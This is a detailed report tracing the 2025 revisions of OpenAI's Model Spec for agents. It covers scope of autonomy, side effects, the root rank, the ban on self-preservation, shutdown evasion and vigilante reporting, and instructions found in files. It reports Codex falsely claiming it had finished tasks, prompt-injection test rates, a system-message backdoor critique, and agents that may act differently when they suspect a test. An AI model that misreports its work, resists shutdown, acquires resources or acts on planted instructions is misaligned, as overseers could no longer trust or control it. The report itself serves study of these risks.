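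Operator's refusals were consistent with the second version of the Spec, which said the model should never refuse a request unless the chain of command required it. Paying a bill through a bank's website is legal, but OpenAI's instructions in the system prompt included a list of tasks to refuse. Those instructions outranked the user's, whether OpenAI was acting as the platform or as the developer of its own product. The Spec allowed these refusals but did not require them, so another company building a browser agent on the same model would have had to write its own restrictions.

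OpenAI states no link between Operator and the February version. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the changes to feedback on the first version, alignment research and experience of serving users. It did not mention Operator or agents, and the system card does not mention the Model Spec. The experience of serving users could include Operator, but the product had been out for less than three weeks. OpenAI also said that early findings from pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, had led to some modifications.

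The announcement also included OpenAI's first results on how well its models followed the Spec. The company had assembled a set of difficult prompts for each principle, and it reported that its models did significantly better on them than its best system from May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to changes in the policies. It did not report a separate result for models that use tools.

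### One word in April, and a dispute about the top rank

Mowshowitz noticed a gap in the three categories of risk. In the February wording, the only causes listed for a model acquiring a wrong goal were misunderstanding the user and believing a third party, and neither originated in the model itself. When he asked OpenAI why, Jason Wolfe, who works on the Model Spec there, replied that this was a copy-editing mistake, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The draft had named misalignment as a cause, but an editor moved the word into the heading and left it out of the list. Wolfe said he would aim to fix it in the next version.

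OpenAI did so on 11 April. In the interim update, OpenAI says that a model might pursue the wrong objective "due to misalignment, misunderstanding the task" or being misled by a third party. This is the overview's only change for agents. The ranks, the desktop example and the ban on messaging the colleague stayed the same. OpenAI kept the three categories until the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI (2025) still listed harmful instructions as a risk in October, but the alternative to refusal had changed from "extra caution" to a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as is safe.

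The restored word raises a problem that OpenAI did not address in April. The remedies for misaligned goals are still to follow the chain of command, think about the user's intent and ask questions. These help a model that has misunderstood its user, but they help much less if the model has goals of its own, because the same model has to apply them. Mowshowitz thought the category was too broad for a similar reason, and suggested splitting it into misunderstandings, obedience to the wrong source, misalignment of the model itself, and other failures to follow the Spec.

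Mowshowitz also thought it was a mistake to assume that OpenAI's models would always be only tools. OpenAI describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". He accepted that this was true of the models of early 2025 and that OpenAI wanted it to stay true. The assumption matters because the chain of command is a way to sort instructions, so it would not cover behaviour that comes from no instruction.

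Mowshowitz wrote that rules for agentic behaviour would come in a future update. He doubted that they would restrain a determined developer, who could build an agent out of a model that merely answers questions. A short program could ask the model which autonomous actions would best resolve the user's problem, and then have them carried out. The model would not have overstepped, because it would only have answered a question. This is a fair objection to relying on the model alone, but a weaker one to having rules at all, since most users of a product like Operator would use it as OpenAI supplied it.

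Mowshowitz's most serious objection was to the top rank, Platform. In the second version, it includes both system messages from OpenAI and the Spec's own strictest rules, so no higher-ranked rule guards the system. OpenAI also tells the model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on, unless a platform-level instruction overrides this. Mowshowitz concluded that platform-level instructions are "essentially a full backdoor", because whoever could write them, potentially including an AI, could direct the model toward any objective. The model would have no grounds of its own for stopping, since it may ignore an instruction only if a higher-ranked or later one overrides it or if the model can't carry it out.

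In OpenAI's defence, only OpenAI adds system messages, and it can already change its models by retraining them. But retraining takes time and involves many people. An intruder or a single employee with access to system messages could probably redirect a model much faster, and if the model was running agents, it would start acting on the new instructions at once. Wolfe's reply addressed only the missing word, not this objection. In September 2025 OpenAI placed a root rank above its own system messages.

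## May to September 2025: Codex, ChatGPT agent and the agreed scope of autonomy

OpenAI released two more agents before it next revised the Model Spec. Codex, released on 16 May 2025, writes and tests software. ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July and combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. Both could take on longer jobs than Operator, and users could leave them unattended for longer. In the 12 September version, OpenAI added a section on how much an agent may do without asking.

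### Codex: isolation first, approval at the end

Programmers gave Codex tasks, such as fixing a bug, and it worked on a copy of the project on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task usually took between 1 and 30 minutes, and a user could run many at once. Users could watch its progress but at launch could not correct it while it worked, so an unclear request might lead to half an hour of work on the wrong thing.

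OpenAI relied mostly on isolation to keep this safe. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that each task ran in its own container, a sealed-off environment that held the user's code and the software needed to run it. OpenAI cut the container's internet connection before the model took over. The agent could then edit files and run commands inside the container, but could not reach the user's computer or an outside database. According to OpenAI, this prevented accidents such as deleting data from a remote database or sending a website so many requests that it stopped working.

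Isolation also limited what a prompt injection could achieve. Someone could still hide an instruction in the project's code, though the model ignored such instructions 98% of the time in OpenAI's tests. If the agent did follow one, it might damage its copy of the project, but it could not send the code to anyone because it had no outside connection.

When Codex finished a job, it showed the user its changes and a log of its actions, and the user decided whether to add the changes to the real project. This single confirmation could wait until the end because nothing Codex did inside the container affected anything outside it.

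A review of this kind depends on honest reporting, but OpenAI found in early testing that Codex often claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI then penalized the model during training for reports that did not match its actions. On artificial tasks with missing files and similar obstacles, the share of cases in which Codex correctly said it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%. In the remaining 15%, the user would need to notice the failure.

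OpenAI relaxed the isolation within three weeks. From 3 June, users could give Codex internet access during a task. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says users had told the company they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. The agent might also need software that the user had forgotten to install. By September, internet access was still off by default, but users could turn it on for each project, either for a list of chosen sites or for the whole internet.

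Codex also ran on programmers' own computers, where its mistakes could do more damage. A sandbox (a set of restrictions enforced by the operating system) blocked network access and stopped the agent from editing files outside the current project. If a command failed inside the sandbox, the user could approve running it with full access. A user in the middle of a job has a reason to approve, because the work may stop otherwise.

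### ChatGPT agent: confirmations on the live web

ChatGPT agent did a wider range of work. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) include buying ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four and turning an analysis of three competitors into a slide deck. The agent had its own virtual computer, with two browsers and a terminal, and could read from services such as Gmail through links that OpenAI calls connectors. Users could interrupt it, ask for a progress summary, or leave and wait for a phone notification. They could also schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a report every Monday.

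On the live web, an order or an email takes effect at once, so a review at the end would come too late. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before finalising actions such as purchases and emails. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, about the same as the two versions of Operator. OpenAI said the true rate was higher, because the test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures.

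A 9% miss rate is more worrying in longer tasks. If a task includes five actions that need confirmation, and the agent's misses are independent, the chance that it fails to ask at least once is almost 40%. The agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

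OpenAI also restricted what the agent could access. The agent could summarise an inbox through a connector, but the user had to log in through the agent's browser before it could act on the email site. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a prompt injection could not extract personal details from it. It also kept Operator's watch mode for sensitive sites, so a user could leave the agent to research competitors but had to supervise it while it tidied their email in the browser.

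The test results partly support this caution. In tests without the monitors and other defences, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the version of Operator based on o3. But it resisted planted instructions to find and send out private data 67% of the time, compared with 75% for that version of Operator. It also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less often (89% compared with 98%).

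### What OpenAI gave as the occasion

In its note of 12 September, OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent and "related research" prompted the new rules, but does not explain what that research was. Neither the note nor the highlights it lists from the Spec's changelog mention Codex. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a new model for Codex, three days after the revision, and that model's system card does not mention the Spec.

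The rules apply to Codex, whatever prompted them. The new section mentions coding assistants, and one of its two examples shows an agent changing a user's code.

### What the user and the agent must agree on

In the section "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", OpenAI accepts that an agent can't ask about every step, but lets it act alone only within limits that both it and the user understand. The wording discussed here is from the 27 October 2025 edition, and OpenAI's notes mention no change to the section since September.

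The section has root-level authority. Users and developers decide what a scope contains, but they can't remove the requirement to have one. A user may let an agent spend $400 or $40,000 but, on a plain reading, may not let it spend with no limit on amount or time.

In the September note, OpenAI compares the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the consultant will do for the client. The first draft of the Spec had compared the model to an employee and did not mention a limit on expenses. The consultant comparison includes one, because a consultant must ask the client before doing extra work or spending more money.

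The comparison fails in two ways. A consultant's scope of work is normally written down before the work starts, while OpenAI's note allows "explicit or implicit agreement". A consultant who goes over budget may also have to cover the extra cost, but an agent has no money of its own, so the user pays for its mistakes unless a shop or OpenAI agrees to a refund.

Under the section itself, a scope must define:

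- which subgoals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money or time spent and data or access required, and how to trade them off against each other
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval

A complete scope would also cover whom the agent may write to, because OpenAI counts sending emails as a side effect elsewhere in the Spec, though it does not list contact with other people as a separate item. Sharing data needs agreement too. A request to book a flight surely implies permission to give the airline the traveller's name, which it needs for the booking, but not the traveller's address book.

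A scope can be set in two main ways. The agent may negotiate it with the user, as in the London example below, or it may be built into the product. In OpenAI's example of the latter, the user has connected ChatGPT to a coding application, turned on an option to apply changes automatically, and asked it to fix a function that fails to release memory. The agent edits the function immediately and then says what it changed. It needs no further approval because the user chose the option and named the function.

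Codex had several limits of this kind before the rule existed. For example, OpenAI instructed the first Codex model not to create new branches (parallel versions of a project) or alter changes already saved to the project's history. Users did not have to negotiate these limits, but some may not have known about them.

OpenAI also says that a good scope should include no more access than necessary, settle the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants, and spare the user needless questions, both while the agent drafts the scope and later. OpenAI compares this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

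OpenAI wants the system to record the scope in a partly structured form so that the platform can check and enforce the limits. Its suggested record has fields for the permitted tools, a cutoff time, the maximum cost and constraints on particular tools, plus space for other details. A payment system could reject any charge above the maximum, even if the model had inferred that the user would accept it, which would be safer than relying on the model to keep track of the limit. The launch post for ChatGPT agent mentions no spending cap or time limit that a user could set, so this part of the text may have described controls the product didn't yet have.

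### Stopping, delegating and asking for more

Once the scope is settled, the agent must keep to it, even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI states that "no exceptions apply". This is stricter than most people would want from a friend, who might well spend an extra £10 to save them £100. The case for strictness is that a limit protects the user only if the agent can't make exceptions on its own judgment. An agent that has misunderstood what the user wants will often conclude that overstepping would help.

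If the agent can't finish the task within the agreed scope, or if a wider scope would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask for approval. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. If the user's assistant wrote "she's fine with the higher price", that would not be enough unless the user had already agreed that the assistant could approve changes.

Every scope must also include what OpenAI calls a "shutdown timer". When it runs out, the agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests no standard length, and the rule is easier to apply to a single job than to a repeated one. If a user schedules ChatGPT agent to write a report every Monday, a timer could limit each run to an hour, but the reports might continue for years after anyone needed them. A timer on the whole series would prevent that, though the user would have to renew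 it occasionally. The rule's wording fits a timer on the series better, because it applies to the scope and not to each piece of work done under it.

The agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise this. For example, it may not rent a faster computer just because the job would then go more quickly. Some of these activities are much less alarming than others. Creating a sub-agent, which means handing part of the work to another agent, can be as harmless as having one agent compare hotels while another compares flights.

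OpenAI probably lists sub-agents because each one makes the work harder to supervise. An agent allowed to delegate must ensure that its sub-agents stay within the same scope and follow any later changes to it. If the user says stop, every sub-agent has to stop too. The same applies to third parties who take on some of the work, and to any sub-agents they use.

These requirements are sensible but harder to carry out than they look. If an agent with a $4,000 budget passes the same limit to two sub-agents, each could spend $4,000 without exceeding its own limit, and the user would owe $8,000. The sensible interpretation is that they all share one budget, so the first agent must divide the money or make all the payments itself. Third parties are a bigger difficulty, because an agent can order its own sub-agents to stop but can only ask a travel agency to, and the agency may already have bought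 the tickets. If the agent takes "must ensure" literally, it should not delegate anything consequential to someone it can't control.

### The business trip to London

OpenAI illustrates a negotiated scope with a user who wants to travel from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March. The user asks for flights, ground transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and writes "Go ahead and book everything through my saved travel account." The agent does not start booking. It replies with a list and asks whether the list is right:

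- flights that arrive in London on 15 March and return on 18 March, non-stop by assumption
- three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf
- airport transfers and local transport
- a total budget of $4,000
- payment through the saved travel account for all bookings
- completion within 24 hours

The user mentioned neither a budget nor a deadline, so the agent proposes both. It also shows that it assumed the user wants to arrive on the 15th. That flight will usually leave San Francisco the day before, so a user who meant to leave on the 15th can correct the mistake before any money is spent. The user also wrote "I need meetings near Canary Wharf", which could be a request to arrange the meetings. The list includes no meetings, so a user who wanted them can say so.

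OpenAI's example ends there. The continuation below uses invented prices and events to show how the scope would work if the user approved the list without changes.

Three hours later the agent finds non-stop flights for $1,900, a hotel near Canary Wharf for $1,350 and transport for $250. The total is $3,500, and everything matches the list. The agent should book it all without asking questions like "Shall I proceed with the hotel?", because the user has already given approval.

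If the only available hotel in the area costs $1,900, the total becomes $4,050. That is $50 outside the scope, so the agent has to ask the user to approve the extra money, even though almost any business traveller would accept it. The agent also may not book a cheaper room that appears after 25 hours, or email the user's clients to suggest meeting times.

The approved list doesn't settle every case. For example, non-stop flights might bring the total to $4,300, while flights with one stop would keep it at $3,700. The agent had written "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and the user did not object. The user might insist on non-stop, or might not have cared enough to comment. A flight with a stop is outside the scope if non-stop is part of the agreement, but the agent may book one to stay within the budget if non-stop is only a preference.

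The agent should ask in this case. In a nearby section, OpenAI tells agents to be cautious when a user's goals are unclear and to minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. Airline tickets are often hard to refund, and asking takes one message. If the user doesn't reply within 24 hours, the agent has to stop with nothing booked. That is annoying, but the user can still make the trip, probably at a higher price.

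The order of the bookings also matters. If the agent bought the flights first and then found that no hotel fitted the remaining budget, it could not finish the job or easily undo the purchase. In OpenAI's sample reply, the agent avoids this by checking the whole trip before it pays for any part, offering to start making reservations "if I can find an itinerary that fits".

One weakness of the example is that the agent chooses the budget. A higher limit makes the task easier to complete, and a busy user may approve $4,000 without wondering whether $3,000 would do. OpenAI's advice to keep scopes narrow should discourage an agent from proposing generous limits, but the example doesn't show how the agent chose its figure.

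### When the agreement is a guess

The rule is hardest to apply when nobody has listed what the agent may do. Suppose a programmer has let an agent apply changes automatically and asks it to fix a failing test. The agent could correct the code, change the test itself, or upgrade a library that the whole project uses, and any of these might make the test pass. The programmer has clearly agreed to some edits, but hasn't said which.

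An agent that puts too much weight on finishing a task will tend to treat whatever works as permitted. OpenAI's experience with Codex gives some reason to expect this. The company trained the first Codex model to keep running tests until they passed, and in early testing the model often claimed success on tasks it could not do. Claiming false success is a different fault from exceeding the agreed scope, but a model that learns mainly from completed tasks could plausibly develop both.

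OpenAI has several safeguards against an agent inferring too much. Activities on the high-risk list require explicit permission. The agent should also lean towards asking before any potentially costly action when an instruction seems to conflict with the user's goal, when the user may have made a mistake such as leaving out a "not", or when it is unclear where an instruction came from. The last case includes instructions that the user pasted in without reading them carefully. Later sections cover side effects and instructions that agents find in web pages and files.

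The strict ban on leaving the scope works well for a budget, because $4,050 is more than $4,000 whatever the agent believes. It works less well when the agent has to infer what was agreed. If the agent mistakenly infers that the programmer agreed to a library upgrade, it can follow the rule as it understands it and still do something the programmer never imagined. OpenAI's requirement that the scope be "mutually understood" excludes such a case in principle, but the agent can't directly check what the programmer understood.

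The opposite error is to ask too often. OpenAI warns that confirmations for trivial actions could train the user to approve everything automatically. It also tells the model to avoid trivial clarifying questions and to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix presumably doesn't want to choose the name of each new variable.

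Agreeing on a scope in advance can replace many small interruptions with one larger one. In the London example, the user reads six lines once instead of approving the flights, the hotel and the transfers separately. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent, however, to ask before completing purchases. This is compatible with agreeing on a scope, since a product may have its own rule about when to pause, but ChatGPT agent's users would probably not have got the full benefit of agreeing on a budget beforehand.

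OpenAI did not say where to draw the line between a trivial question and a consequential one. A rough test is to compare the inconvenience of asking with the harm from a wrong guess multiplied by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that a $900 non-refundable ticket is for the wrong day, guessing costs $90 on average, so a short question is well worth asking. A variable name that the programmer dislikes is easy to change, so the agent should pick one without asking.

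This test has the same weakness as the rule, because the agent has to estimate the probability itself. An overconfident agent will estimate a 1% chance that the day is wrong and buy the ticket, while an overcautious one will ask about the variable name. OpenAI's published test results for Operator and ChatGPT agent include no figure for unnecessary confirmations.

OpenAI's proposed record is useful because software can enforce some limits without the agent having to guess. A program can check a maximum cost, a deadline or a list of permitted tools, but it can't easily check whether "fix the failing test" includes upgrading a library. The agent still has to guess or ask about that kind of limit. Infobae lists clearer guidance on authorisation among the changes OpenAI made in October 2026.

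## September 2025: controlling side effects and ruling out goals of the model's own

An agent usually has several ways to do a job within the agreed scope, such as deleting files or moving them to free disk space. "Control and communicate side effects", the other rule for agents that OpenAI added on 12 September 2025, is about choosing between these options. In the same version, OpenAI ranked the Spec's strictest rules above its own system messages and added a section called "No other objectives", which rules out goals that nobody has given the model.

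The wording discussed below is again that of the 27 October edition, and OpenAI's notes list no specific change to either section since September.

### What the agent has to weigh

In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) lists several considerations for an agent that is choosing how to act:

- It should avoid irreversible actions where it can, such as deleting the only copy of a file.
- It should do no more than the objective needs. If the user needs 10 gigabytes for a software update, emptying a 200-gigabyte photo library is out of proportion.
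- It should avoid bad surprises, meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user might not have intended to allow.
- It should prefer approaches that are easy to reverse, ideally without the user's help. An agent can move an archived email back itself, but if it closes an account, the user may have to prove their identity to reopen it.
- It should disrupt people as little as possible, including people who aren't users. Moving a meeting might suit the user but inconvenience eleven colleagues.

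OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing documents on other systems and expanding permissions. Even generating text counts, because it may use the user's time and money.

Opening a web page can also have side effects. In one example, a user asks about a US tax credit and gives their income and social security number. The agent finds a page that recommends "instant" verification through a web address containing both numbers. Opening that address would irreversibly send the numbers to whoever runs the site. The compliant agent keeps searching and answers from official sources. OpenAI therefore wants the agent to judge both the tool and whoever receives the data, since a trustworthy browser can still send data to a malicious site.

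The agent must balance all this against finishing the task quickly and well. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI calls the guidance a "decision rubric", which helps a model make consistent choices in grey areas where no mechanical rule would work. OpenAI doesn't assign weights to the considerations, so the agent must judge how much extra time a safer method is worth.

If the user's preferences are unclear, OpenAI wants the agent to settle them as part of the scope when that is practical. Otherwise, the agent should make an assumption that would be acceptable across the plausible cases, without taking significant risks the user hasn't approved. Suppose a user asks an agent to compress their photos. Most people wouldn't notice a small loss of quality, but a photographer might. If the disk has room, the agent can compress copies and keep the originals, which would suit either kind of user.

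The rule filled a gap in the February version, which treated deleting the files on a desktop the same as moving them to a folder, because both depended on a guess. It also gave the agent a way to limit the damage from its own mistakes, since an agent can't notice all of them but can make many easier to repair. In February, OpenAI (2025) said a model could reduce the impact of execution errors by reasoning carefully, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they needed. By October, that list began with "controlling side effects".

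### Telling the user, before and after

OpenAI summarises the rule in its release note as a duty to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". The section in the Spec, however, contains no general requirement to disclose every irreversible action, and it covers communication mainly through an example and a list of precautions.

In the example about disclosure before acting, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the compliant answer, the agent warns that both could be hard to undo. It offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. The other answer starts both jobs immediately, without showing what they will affect.

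The agent is questioning a fairly clear instruction to delete emails, which is reasonable because it has to guess which newsletters the user reads and which emails count as promotional. Questioning the instruction would be less reasonable if the user had asked the agent to delete everything from one named sender. In the original example, if the user replies "No, just delete them," the agent should presumably go ahead.

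For irreversible actions, OpenAI suggests precautions in case the plan fails or the system stops suddenly because of a crash or a request to stop work. The agent can first make a backup or do a dry run, going through the steps without making the changes. It can record what it has done and how to reverse it or limit the damage, and keep its work easy to follow so that authorised people can monitor it and intervene. OpenAI says the precautions "may include" these, so it does not require all of them every time.

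A record is particularly useful when an agent stops partway through a task. If the agent has renamed 1,400 of 3,000 files, the user can check the record to see which ones.

### An illustration: freeing disk space

In an example with invented figures, a user asks an agent to free space on a laptop, and the agent finds 40 gigabytes of old project files. Asking about them would take 5 minutes of the user's time. Deleting them would be wrong in 2% of cases, and the user would then need 8 hours to rebuild the lost work.

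The expected loss from deleting without asking is 2% of 480 minutes, or 9.6 minutes. Asking takes 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1%.

That assumes the user's answer is always right. If the user glances at the list and catches only half the mistakes, asking takes 5 minutes and leaves an expected loss of 4.8 minutes. The total of 9.8 minutes is slightly worse than not asking. The agent could ask a better question than "Delete old files?" by naming the newest file and saying it found no other copy.

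The answer changes if the agent can move the files to a connected external drive with plenty of room. If the user turns out to need them, copying them back takes 10 minutes. The expected loss is then 2% of 10 minutes, or 0.2 minutes, so the agent should archive the files without asking.

| What the agent does | Expected cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 9.6 minutes |
| Asks, and the user catches every mistake | 5 minutes |
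| Asks, and the user catches half the mistakes | 9.8 minutes |
| Archives and says where the files are | 0.2 minutes |
| Archives and says nothing | Up to 9.6 minutes |

The agent still has to tell the user where the files are, because they are only easy to recover if the user knows. A user who finds an empty folder may conclude that the files are gone and spend 8 hours rebuilding them. They might also wipe the external drive next month, thinking it holds nothing important. The agent can prevent both with one sentence.

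If the only place to archive the files is an online storage service, the agent may have to pay a monthly fee or upload a client's confidential documents. OpenAI lists both spending money and sending sensitive data as side effects, so in that case the agent should probably ask first.

An average also doesn't show how much the worst-affected users lose. If deletion were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the expected loss would be 2.4 minutes and the calculation would favour deleting without asking. But one user in 200 would lose a working day, with no way to recover the files. OpenAI singles out irreversible actions and lasting harm, so an agent following the rule should still look for a way to keep the files.

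### Acting as if the consequences are real

OpenAI and others often test agents with simulated mailboxes, shops and databases. An agent may notice that something looks artificial and conclude that its actions don't matter. OpenAI tells it to act as if side effects are real, even if it is probably in a simulation, in training or under evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

OpenAI wants models to behave consistently in training, testing and real use because this makes them reliable and lets the company measure their safety properly. If an agent deletes a database because it thinks the database is fake, the testers can't tell what it would have done with a real one. The agent could also be wrong. If it is 95% sure each time that it is in a test, and that confidence is accurate, one in twenty of those deletions destroys real data.

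Under the exception for explicit instructions, the agent can experiment freely if a developer tells it that it is working on a disposable copy, but not if it is only guessing. OpenAI advises developers to describe their tools well enough for the model to treat a user's own computer differently from a disposable sandbox.

It is hard to check whether a model follows this rule, because an agent that is careful only when it suspects a test would perform well in the test and badly afterwards. A test can reveal the opposite fault, where an agent becomes careless when it suspects a test.

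### Root above System

In the February version, OpenAI's system messages shared the top rank, Platform, with the Spec's strictest rules. The review *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objected that anyone who could write at that level could change the other rules.

In September, OpenAI renamed Platform to Root and moved it above System. The full order became root, system, developer, user, guideline. OpenAI said this made clear which parts of the Spec nobody could override in any conversation. It did not mention the review. By October, OpenAI had removed the exception that let a platform-level instruction switch the model to another version of the Spec. The model should now ignore other versions, regardless of any system message.

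OpenAI illustrates the change with a system message that puts the model in a "special 'safety testing mode'" and tells it to ignore all safety policies. When a user then asks for content that a root-level rule forbids, the model should still refuse. OpenAI says models without such limits can be very useful for safety testing, but the models it deploys publicly should follow the root-level rules. It can therefore still run internal models that don't follow these rules.

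The System level is for rules that OpenAI wants to vary, for instance between products or according to a user's age. The February and October texts differ as follows:

| Rule or instruction | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system messages | Platform | System |
| Treat untrusted text as information by default | Platform | Root |
| Act within an agreed scope of autonomy | No such section | Root |
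| Control and communicate side effects | No such section | Root |
| No other objectives | No such section | Root |
| Comply with applicable laws | Platform | System |

The last row shows a surprising change. In February, OpenAI expressly banned the model from taking illegal actions itself. By October, the rule said that the model "should operate within applicable legal constraints" and no longer mentioned illegal actions. Its rank also meant that a system message could override it. OpenAI probably wanted flexibility because some local laws require a model to change its answers, which is the subject of much of the new text. But an agent can break the law through its actions as well as its words, and the old wording was clearer about that.

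In this version, placing the agent rules at Root stopped developers and users from switching them off. A company building a purchasing agent could set a large budget, but it could not tell the agent to disregard irreversible consequences. If a user said that speed mattered more to them than tidiness, the agent was supposed to work faster and leave more of a mess, but it still had to weigh side effects.

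A misused system message could still be dangerous after the change. The rule on scope forbids hacking, deception, resource acquisition and self-modification unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them, and a system message can contain such instructions. On a plain reading, an intruder who could write system messages could therefore still authorise an agent to gather computing power. Other root-level rules would stop some of the worst uses, such as help with weapons or other illicit activity. The split best protects rules that have no exception for authorised activity.

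### Goals the model may not have

Under "No other objectives", OpenAI says the model may pursue only goals that follow from its applicable instructions and from the version of the Spec it was trained on. It gives three groups of goals that the model must not add to these:

- revenue or sales for OpenAI or another provider of language models
- aims that would strengthen or protect the model, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources
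- acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example as a whistleblower or a vigilante

The list is not meant to be complete. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI also describes the section as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In the Spec's example, a user with little money is considering a paid plan, and the model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough. For an agent that chooses and buys software for someone, this would mean not favouring OpenAI's products just because they are OpenAI's.

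The second group matters most for agents. A model can resist being switched off without wanting to survive. Almost any long task goes better with more computing power, more passwords and no interruptions, so an agent trained to complete tasks could seek all three to achieve its user's goal.

OpenAI allows the model to consider these factors when doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following the chain of command. This exception is sensible when an agent warns that the laptop's battery will run out before a backup finishes. But an agent with a report due in the morning could use the same exception to justify blocking a shutdown, since it can't finish the report if it is off.

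Other rules for agents require an agent to obey a request to stop work, stop when its agreed time runs out, and have explicit authorisation to acquire resources. Under the rule on side effects, it should also prepare for a sudden shutdown. If it expects an interruption, it should save its work so that somebody can resume it, and should not try to prevent the interruption.

OpenAI also tightened an older sentence. In February, it told the model never to pursue goals autonomously in ways its instructions did not directly state or imply. By October, "implied" had become "logically dictated". The stricter wording is probably meant to rule out new goals while still allowing ordinary steps towards a goal the user has stated, because OpenAI also tells the model to interpret instructions by their intent and context. Read literally, it would make an agent useless, since "sort out my inbox" doesn't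 logically dictate archiving any particular message.

### An agent that finds wrongdoing

The ban on acting as an enforcer is the part of the section most open to dispute. If an agent reconciling a car-parts manufacturer's test records finds that someone has copied passing results into the entries for brakes that failed, the ban forbids it to email the regulator on its own initiative.

One argument for the ban is that, as OpenAI points out, a model rarely knows a user's full situation or which safeguards exist outside the conversation. The brake records might come from a training exercise, or the company's lawyers might already have reported the matter.

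The number of agents makes this worse. In an invented example, agents examine the records of a million companies, one in a thousand of which has committed serious fraud. If the agents recognise 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of the honest companies, they would send 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so only about one accusation in twelve would be right. The honest companies would have to defend themselves, and the regulator might stop reading the reports.

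An agent that reported crimes would also be easier to manipulate. An attacker could plant false evidence of fraud in a mailbox, along with the address of a supposed investigator, and hope the agent would send the company's files there. A human employee might fall for this too, but the attacker could try the same message on thousands of agents.

OpenAI's broader argument is that if it trained models to decide which wrongs justify acting against a user, it would be making that moral decision for everyone who uses them. It makes the same argument against models pursuing the good of humanity on their own.

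The objection is that an agent may then do nothing about serious wrongdoing that only it has noticed. In the brake example, the agent can tell the user, but the user may be the person who falsified the records. The agent should refuse to help with the falsification, because another root-level rule forbids it to facilitate illicit behaviour. If the user then closes the session, nobody else learns about the brakes. Many people would think badly of an accountant who refused to help with the falsification but told nobody else about it.

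OpenAI replies in a comment below the ban that it does not rely on models to report people. It uses automated monitoring to detect possible violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The human review should prevent many of the false reports in the illustration.

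The reply covers only some cases. Faulty brakes might count as a severe risk to public safety, but ordinary accounting fraud probably would not. The monitoring also targets misuse of OpenAI's services, and a user who asks an agent to reconcile records may not be misusing them. OpenAI says only that it "may" refer a case, so it does not promise a report even when one would be justified.

Another root-level rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. If a video shows a user working under unstable scaffolding, the model should interrupt with a warning. If a user is frightened of someone lingering outside their home, it should tell them to call emergency services. But OpenAI labels the answer "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping, although this user might well welcome the call. In these examples, the model warns and advises, and the user decides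 what to do.

That works when the user is the person in danger, but much less well when the danger is to somebody else and the user doesn't care. The duty to prevent harm could then conflict with the ban on acting as an enforcer. OpenAI says a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, which favours the passivity that the objection is about.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by instructing agents in advance. A compliance department could tell an agent to send any suspicious test record to a named officer, which would make reporting one of the agent's assigned goals. But a company whose managers are falsifying the records is unlikely to give that instruction.

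## October to December 2025: when a tool output may be followed

The rules of September 2025 limit how far an agent may go on its user's behalf. In the version of 27 October, OpenAI addressed when an agent may follow an instruction it finds in a file or web page rather than in a message from its user. Since the first draft, the Model Spec had barred agents from following such instructions unless somebody with authority had explicitly told them to. This rule protects a user whose agent reads strangers' emails, but it works badly for an agent that writes software.

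### Instructions that come with the code

A software project usually contains instructions for the people who work on it. A README file explains how to install and run the program. A contribution guide sets out how to name things, which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. Some projects also have an AGENTS.md file with the same kind of guidance for coding agents. Programmers leave shorter instructions in comments, which are notes inside the code that the computer skips.

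An agent reads all of these by opening files with a tool, so they are tool outputs, and on a strict reading of the old rule they have no authority. Suppose AGENTS.md contains the line "Never edit the billing folder by hand", because another program rebuilds that folder every night. A programmer asks for a change to the invoices, and the quickest way to make it is to edit a file in the billing folder. An agent that took instructions only from its user might edit that file, and the nightly rebuild would erase the change.

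In another invented case, the agent tries to start a program and gets an error message that a component is missing, with the command to install it. The old rule forbade the agent to obey the message, but the agent could still treat the command as information about what would probably work, and run it because the user wants the program to start. The line about the billing folder is harder to handle this way because it gives no reason. An agent that treats it only as information may weigh it against the user's request and decide to make the edit.

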